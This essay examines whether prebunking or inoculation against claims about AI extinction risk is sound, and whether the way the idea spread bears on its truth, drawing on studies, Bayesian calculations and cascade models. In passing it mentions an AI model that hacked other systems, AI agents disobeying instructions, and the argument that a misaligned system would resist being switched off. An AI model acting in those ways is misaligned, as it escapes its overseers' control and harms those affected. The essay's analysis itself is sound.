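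*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, which combined 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, reached the opposite conclusion. It found that inoculation and media literacy training made people more likely to call items false but no better at telling true items from false ones, while paying people for correct answers did improve their judgement. But most participants had not received an inoculation. According to *Supporting Information for The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation*, only 729 of the 19,260 people in the preliminary analysis had. In the extended analysis 4,177 had, of whom 1,466 also received feedback. The result is therefore weaker evidence against inoculation than the total number of participants suggests.

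*Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* is larger still, with 85,373 participants in 40 studies. It reports that inoculation reduced the credibility of misleading content by 0.35 standard deviations and people's willingness to share it by 0.23. These figures can't settle the dispute because they concern only misleading content, which people would also believe and share less if inoculation had made them more distrustful in general.

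One of the newest trials found no sign of added distrust, but little average benefit either. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) briefed Americans on 13 groups of persuasion strategies common in false claims and reminded them that using one does not make a claim false. All the false claims in the test were written by AI. On a seven-point scale, briefed participants rated true and false claims 0.23 points further apart than people who received no briefing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Belief in true claims was almost identical in every group.

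The effect of inoculation can also be narrow. In exploratory results from *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, inoculated people were slightly better at judging false statements in favour of delaying climate action, by 0.11 standard deviations. They were no better at judging true statements or false ones that supported climate action.

Inoculation probably improves people's judgement a little in some settings. It also risks making people more distrustful in general, but the better trials suggest that careful wording can avoid this.

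### What is different about AI x-risk

These studies could all count correct answers because the researchers knew which claims were true. Nobody can do that for the claim that AI will cause human extinction. If an inoculation lowered belief in that claim from 63% to 58%, this would show that it had persuaded people, but not that it had improved their judgement. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* points out that McGuire's theory assumes people's original beliefs are accurate, which is often untrue of controversial subjects.

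Experts can't supply the missing answer because they disagree. Field found that they fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. Yet 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Inoculating people with the claim that experts dismiss the danger, or that experts agree AI will kill everyone, would therefore spread misinformation.

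Inoculation is also difficult because most people have already met the idea, at least in films. Inoculating them now would be more like treating an infection than preventing one. Guo and colleagues' results are discouraging. Their briefing widened the gap between true and false claims by 0.42 points on unfamiliar topics but by only 0.04 on familiar ones. They measured familiarity after the briefing and relied on people's own reports, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

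Effective altruism is a better candidate for inoculation because so few people know what it is. The caricatures that effective altruists fear could inoculate people against the real ideas, since presenting a caricature and then rebutting it is close to McGuire's method. The administration's attacks in September 2026 may have had this effect on people who had never heard of the movement, but no one has tested this.

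New events can also undo an inoculation against AI x-risk. If officials had told the public in 2025 that AI agents only do what their users ask, news of the OpenAI model that hacked other systems in 2026 would have discredited the officials and made warnings about x-risk more believable. New events are unlikely to lend similar support to the claim that vaccines cause autism. The safest approach would be to refute specific errors, such as the idea that an AI system must hate people to be dangerous to them.

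Teaching people to recognise manipulation techniques, instead of refuting specific claims, does not avoid these problems. Guo and colleagues analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims, most of them rated false or misleading. About 65% appealed to authority and 30% to fear. Warnings about AI extinction often appeal to both, especially when famous professors sign them, but accurate hurricane warnings do too. The same training would also make people suspicious of Trump's allies, because their stories about secret coordination use another familiar technique.

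Their reminder that persuasion does not prove a claim false may therefore be essential. Without it, the list of strategies lowered one AI model's (Gemini 2.5 Flash) belief in true claims but not in false ones. They did not find this effect in people.

Weiss-Blatt's suggestion that journalists report who funds warnings about AI resembles the first step of an inoculation. Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, warned people about dubious experts on subjects other than AI. The warning made people less likely to choose unreliable sources but did not neutralise the misinformation. If disclosing funding works similarly, fewer people might read an article warning about AI, but those who did might be no less worried.

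### The same tool facing the other way

People who take existential risk from AI seriously have also proposed inoculation. *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (Baum, 2018) was the first study of how to counter false claims about superintelligence, meaning AI much more intelligent than people in all major respects. Baum, who heads a think tank called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argued that bad information could lead people to build a dangerous system, or to abandon a safe one that could have prevented other catastrophes.

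Baum's main example is an unfounded dismissal by Pinker, who wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build AGI, and that the concept was "barely coherent". Baum answered that a survey had found 45 such projects, including one at Pinker's university. To inoculate people, Baum would tell them about these projects before they heard anyone deny that they existed. He might also explain why someone would deny it, for example because the danger conflicts with a story in which science always brings progress.

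Baum wrote that claims about superintelligence need more caution than claims about vaccines, and he tried to stay neutral on open questions. He suggested that AI researchers might dismiss the danger to protect their funding and reputation, but also that people who care deeply about catastrophes might be too ready to believe in one. He acknowledged that companies, governments and "even concerned citizens" could all spread deliberate falsehoods.

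His definition of misinformation is less careful, because it covers any incorrect claim, even one that nobody yet knows is incorrect. For example, one side must be wrong about whether it will be possible to test a superintelligent system safely, so by this definition that side is already spreading misinformation. Each side could then use the definition to justify inoculating the public against the other.

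Explaining opponents' motives creates a similar problem. The explanation may be true, but Pinker's love of progress has no bearing on how many AGI projects exist. Sacks does the same when he attributes AI warnings to a network of wealthy donors.

The target of such measures can easily grow from false claims to scepticism in general. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) adopted Baum's list of measures, including inoculation, as ways to reduce scepticism about AI risk, though a sceptic may have made no false statement. The list also includes creating "reputation costs" and legal requirements, which would be much harsher on an honest sceptic than a rebuttal. Baum's companion paper, *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, had considered the possibility that people would deliberately sow doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation. Someone who suspects every sceptic of doing this will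 find such measures easier to justify.

### The missing trial

No one appears to have published an experiment that inoculated people against the argument for AI x-risk and then exposed them to it in full. The closest is a series of small polls in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*. When Americans saw arguments for AI risk alongside counterarguments, they lowered their estimate of the danger more often than they raised it. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments, estimates rose by an average of 1.3%. This suggests that rebuttals matter, but people read them together with the arguments, so the polls do not test whether hearing rebuttals first protects people. Kestin and Soares recorded a rise in estimates at a Harvard event even though the audience also heard objections there.

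A proper trial would need three groups, with people assigned to them at random.

| Group | First session | Two weeks later | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Unrelated article | Unrelated article | Shows opinion without either message |
| Control | Unrelated article | Full warning about AI extinction | Shows what the warning does by itself |
| Inoculation | Warning of the coming message, with a weakened argument and a refutation | Full warning about AI extinction | Shows how much of that effect the inoculation prevents |

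Suppose that after reading the warning, 63% of the control group saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, as in *Politico*'s September poll, compared with 58% of the inoculated group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size at the usual 5% threshold, each group would need about:

7.85 × (0.63 × 0.37 + 0.58 × 0.42) ÷ (0.63 − 0.58)² ≈ 1,500 people

The three groups would need 4,500 people in total, or 6,000 if a quarter dropped out between sessions. The election-rumour trial was about that size, so this is feasible. But if the true difference were 2.5 points, each group would need almost 6,000 people. Testing whether inoculation works differently on Democrats and Republicans would also take a much larger sample.

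The researchers should also ask about claims they can check. These should include true alarming claims, such as a real case of an AI agent disobeying instructions, invented alarming claims, and both true and false reassuring ones. If inoculated people rejected the real incidents along with the invented ones, the inoculation would have spread distrust.

A second version of the trial could inoculate people against the claim that AI warnings are just marketing, then show them an article that makes that claim. The researchers should question everyone again months later. *Prebunking misinformation on social media* (2026) describes an Instagram field study with a follow-up after five months, so a delayed follow-up is feasible even outside a survey panel.

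### Who may inoculate the public?

If such a trial succeeded, a government or company could use the method on millions of people. Governments are already somewhat interested in it. *Inoculation Theory*, a brief held by the US defence department's technical library, discusses inoculation as "force protection" against misinformation, fake news and conspiracy theories.

There is a reasonable case for letting officials try to inoculate the public against these ideas. Governments warn people about investment scams before the scammers call, and few object. An official who believes that fear of AI is mistaken, and that it will deprive the country of jobs or medical discoveries, is entitled to argue this in public. Arguing before opponents have spoken seems no worse than arguing afterwards. People who hear the official's case are still free to read the other side.

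But inoculating people against a contested claim carries a risk that a measles vaccine doesn't, because nobody benefits from catching measles. The inoculation might protect people from an error, or it might stop them from taking in a warning they need. The method works equally well in both cases because it depends on what people hear first, not on who is right. If the claim concerns extinction, a mistake could be impossible to undo.

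Another problem with inoculation is that it presents a weakened argument, and the inoculator has an incentive to choose a version that is easy to refute. Readers who later encounter the full argument may think they have already heard it and dismiss it. A fair teacher who doubts that AI is dangerous would still present the best case for the danger and then explain what is wrong with it.

Inoculation is a more serious concern when companies do it, because they have conflicts of interest. Baum points out that the tobacco industry pioneered the use of falsehoods to avoid regulation in the 1950s, and that AI companies could follow its example. An AI company that taught the public to resist claims that its products were dangerous would be in much the same position as a cigarette maker, even if its staff sincerely believed the products were safe. Safety groups don't usually sell AI, but they have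 conflicts of interest too, since their donations and their staff's careers depend on public concern.

Whether inoculation works may also depend on who delivers it. *Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires* found that inoculation against vaccine misinformation succeeded where trust in politics was low, while ordinary health advocacy made matters worse. But *When Truth Misleads* argues that people who distrust the authority behind an inoculation may dismiss it or react against it. Since most Americans disapprove of Trump's handling of AI, an official campaign against AI x-risk ideas would probably persuade mainly his supporters and widen the gap between the parties.

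A defensible rule would limit official inoculation to claims that evidence has already shown to be false, and would require the sponsor to identify itself and present the strongest form of the opposing argument. Under that rule, a government could prepare people for fake videos of an AI system threatening to kill them, but could not try to lower the public's estimate of the risk of extinction. A safety group could warn people about the false claim that nobody is trying to build AGI, but could not teach them that anyone who doubts the danger must be working for the industry.

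## Does the way an idea spreads tell us whether it is true?

A warning can spread through friends, grants and newspapers and still be correct, but critics of AI existential-risk ideas often reason as though it couldn't. The commentary in Fast Company Middle East denies that the end of humanity is among the risks of today's AI, then adds that the story of annihilation "did not emerge naturally". Readers could easily take this as a reason to think the story is false.

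Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument. *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* illustrates it with an imaginary virus that makes people believe sunlight is extremely dangerous. Anyone who learns that they have the virus should stop trusting their fear of sunlight, because they would feel it whether or not sunlight was dangerous. Applied to AI x-risk, the argument goes:

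1. People believe that AI could end humanity because their friends do, because donors pay for work on it, and because the belief brings them status.
2. Friends, funding and status would have had this effect even if AI were harmless.
3. So the fact that these people hold the belief is no evidence that it is true.

The conclusion follows, but both premises are disputable. Much of the public was already worried about AI in 2015, when few people had any contact with the movement or its donors. Funding and friendship also depend partly on the arguments, since a donor may fund work on AI because the case for the danger convinced them. If sound arguments convince people more often than unsound ones, a false idea would have attracted less money.

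### Where a belief came from

Even if both premises are true, the argument doesn't show that AI is safe. Rejecting a claim merely because of how people came to believe it is the genetic fallacy. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains that a bad origin can leave a belief unjustified without making it probably false. A belief that comes from a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is unjustified, but the toy is right half the time. To show that a belief is probably false, a critic would need to trace it to a source that is usually wrong, such as an astrologer who makes very detailed predictions. Friends and employers are more reliable than that, since people also learn many true things from them.

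Klement thinks the origins of a belief can still defeat the argument that it must be true because nothing else would explain why so many thoughtful people hold it. A critic can answer that argument by showing that wishful thinking or pressure to conform explains the belief. This reply can work against "Hundreds of professors signed the statement," but not against the claim that a powerful system with the wrong goals would resist being switched off, because that claim doesn't rest on who believes it.

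Anyone can examine claims like that directly. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out the main arguments with replies. One is that highly competent systems with goals of their own will gain power and steer the future away from what people value. One reply is that the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations, so anyone who defends the argument must explain why corporations are not an existential risk. Readers can weigh that reply without knowing who funded either side. Sceptics' arguments need the same scrutiny, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* notes that academics have given them little rigorous attention.

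Yudkowsky, who wrote much of the early case for AI x-risk, discussed the problem in *The Genetic Fallacy*. The chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but the dream no longer matters because experiments have confirmed the structure. Yudkowsky adds that where such clear-cut evidence is missing, people need to consider where an idea came from. Nobody can test human extinction by experiment, so by his own standard it is fair to ask where the idea of AI x-risk came from.

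He also advises people who lose faith in a source to doubt everything they learned from it, and to be very suspicious if its early suggestions all still seem right. This advice applies to AI safety workers who dropped the EA label after the FTX scandal but kept its conclusions about AI. They may have less to re-examine than it seems, because the scandal discredited a donor's honesty rather than anyone's reasoning about AI.

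### The same arguments, different conclusions

People's friends and teachers can also affect which arguments they find convincing. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that Oxford graduates of his generation tended to accept a distinction between statements that are true by definition and statements whose truth depends on facts about the world. Harvard graduates tended to reject it, although they knew the same arguments. Cohen found it disturbing that he might hold his view because of where he had studied.

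Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, argues that learning that an irrelevant factor influenced a belief should lower a person's confidence only if it gives them good reason, independent of the disputed belief and the arguments for it, to think they are mistaken. She imagines volunteers who read data on pet therapy and find it convincing. The researchers then reveal that hidden images primed half of them to read the data that way. A volunteer can't use how convincing the data seemed as evidence that they weren't primed. They have a 50% chance of having been primed, so they should be less confident.

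By this test, "you only believe that because your friends do" is not enough, because it points to a possible error without making one likely. An effective altruist would have more reason to worry if equally able people elsewhere had studied the same arguments and mostly rejected them. The experts in Field's survey split into two camps, but they had not all read the same research, so the comparison with Oxford and Harvard is imperfect. As far as the comparison holds, both camps should be less confident, including the sceptics.

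### What popularity is worth

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much an idea's spread should matter. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the warnings about AI are right. They estimate that such an idea would spread widely with a probability of 0.8 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. When they learn that it has spread, their estimate should become:

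(0.10 × 0.8) ÷ (0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.6) = 0.08 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 13%

The table shows how the answer changes with other assumptions, all of them invented.

| Chance of spreading if true | Chance of spreading if false | A 10% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 47% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 8% |

A debunker who shows that the idea would have spread equally well if it were false brings the estimate back to its original 10%. To lower it below that, they would have to show that false ideas of this kind spread better than true ones. Pointing out that frightening stories attract readers isn't enough, because true stories can be frightening too.

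Public opinion probably doesn't track the danger of AI closely, since Americans' worry fell after 2023 while AI systems kept improving. The spread of the idea among engineers who test these systems should be better evidence, because they are more likely to notice if the warnings are wrong.

### When followers add nothing

People can all end up wrong together even if each reasons well and wants only the right answer. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing in turn between two restaurants. General opinion favours restaurant A by 51% to 49%. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favour restaurant B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first, and everyone ends up at A.

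The first person goes to A. The second sees this and infers that the first had a tip for A, which cancels her own tip for B. She falls back on general opinion and goes to A as well. She would have gone there whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and reasons the same way. All 100 end up at A, although their tips taken together make it almost certain that B is better.

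Economists call this an information cascade. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculated how often one goes wrong. In their simplest model neither option starts ahead, and people who are undecided toss a coin. If each tip is right with probability p, the chance that the crowd eventually settles on the wrong option is:

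(2 − p)(1 − p) ÷ [2(1 − p + p²)]

With tips that are right 70% of the time, the crowd has about a 25% chance of settling on the wrong choice. There is a 79% chance that copying begins after only two people have chosen, and people who join after that add no evidence. If 100 people with such tips voted without seeing one another's choices, the majority would almost certainly be right.

The outcome is much better when people share their evidence as well as their choices. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains that the shared pool of information then keeps growing and the group eventually settles on the right answer. A signature on the extinction statement reveals only a choice, whereas a long post on the EA Forum gives reasons that others can check. The movement's habit of arguing in public should therefore give it some protection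 against settling on a wrong answer. But a hundred posts that restate Bostrom's book count as only one piece of evidence, and Austin Chen's "vague obligation to join in" with the smart people he trusted resembles joining the restaurant queue because others are in it.

Cascades are also fragile, because they rest on so little information that a little new information can reverse them. The core of the AI safety movement has held its view for about two decades despite plenty of criticism, which doesn't look like a pure cascade. But salaries and friendships could also have kept the belief in place.

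### A thousand signatures

Experts who reach their opinions without copying one another may still share teachers, books and assumptions, and so make the same mistakes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of such sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. If n people are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have a correlation of r, their average is as precise as that of this many independent people:

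n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

If 1,000 people sign a statement and the correlation between their errors (r) is only 0.1, their signatures are equivalent to 1,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.1), or about 10, independent opinions. Another 9,000 signatures would add less than a tenth of one opinion, because the total can never exceed 1 ÷ r. Since r measures correlation between errors, the count isn't reduced when experts agree only because they all see the truth. Nobody has measured this correlation for AI researchers.

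If Rao is right that the movement's members seldom doubt their own models, their errors may be closely correlated. Forecasters who rely on the same faulty model will all be wrong for the same reason, even if their probabilities differ.

Warnings from even ten independent experts can be strong evidence. If each expert is a third more likely to give a warning when the danger is real (a probability of 0.8 rather than 0.6), ten warnings would raise a reader's belief in the danger from 10% to about 66%. But this calculation assumes that every expert consulted gave a warning, and a petition leaves out everyone who refused to sign. Surveys that also reach sceptics, such as the 2023 one in which AI researchers put the risk at about 5%, are better evidence.

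### The sceptics' friends and money

A debunker could make the same argument about people who dismiss existential risk from AI. Investors may call the danger a fantasy because their colleagues do, because their funds own shares in AI companies, or because the president they support calls it a hoax. They would have these reasons even if the danger were real.

In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne asks how often people can rationally keep their own view by attributing bias to those who disagree. Someone who looks for bias only in opponents will grow more confident without learning anything about AI. If both sides' opinions are equally unreliable, neither side's numbers should count for much, and people have to judge the question by the arguments.

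An opinion about AI risk is harder to explain away when it goes against the speaker's interest or comes from outside the relevant network, which is the AI safety movement for warnings and the AI industry and its political allies for dismissals.

| Who | View of AI x-risk | Outside the relevant network? | Against their interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk and Sam Altman | Serious | No | Unclear |
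| Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic | Serious | Probably not | Probably, since he gave up his job |
| *Qiushi*, the Chinese party journal | Serious | Yes | No, since the danger supports state control |
| Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive | Sceptical | No | No |
| Timnit Gebru | Sceptical | Yes, she is a critic of the industry | Unclear, since her field competes for attention |
| Horizon fellows who wrote against apocalyptic arguments | Sceptical | Probably | Probably, given who funds the programme |

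Musk and Altman are hard to classify because observers disagree about what is in their interest. The Star's *The fight over a ‘dangerous’ ideology shaping AI debate* (2023) reports that both signed letters about extinction but "stand to benefit" from arguing that only their products can save humanity. Trump instead assumes that the regulation they ask for could bankrupt them.

Few people on either side pass both tests, and those who do may still be wrong. Klement gives the example of a politician who supports gun control although it costs her campaign donations. Voters may admire her courage, but that doesn't make her position correct. Being an outsider doesn't make someone right either, since an outsider may know little about AI. Gebru is better informed than most, but one of her main objections is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and it could do so even if the danger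 is real.

### How the movement earned suspicion

Effective altruists have given outsiders some good reasons to discount what they say. When influential people advise others to keep quiet about AI in public, as Scott Alexander did in 2015, later statements become harder to trust. Undisclosed funding has a similar effect, because a reader may count a nonprofit's warning and a news story about the same danger as two independent sources when one donor paid for both.

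The field's research also gets too little outside checking. Of the ten alignment papers that Navaie examined, none had independent verification, only four reported how systems behaved in the worst case or under attack, and only one met his standard for openness. He proposes a code of eight principles that would require researchers to document their safety claims so that outsiders could inspect and challenge them. If the field adopted such a code, false claims would spread less easily, and agreement among its members would be better evidence that they are right.

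Weak checking is a reason to trust these researchers less, but not to think AI is safe. Much of their work concerns whether particular methods can keep AI systems under control. If they have overestimated those methods, the danger is greater than they think.
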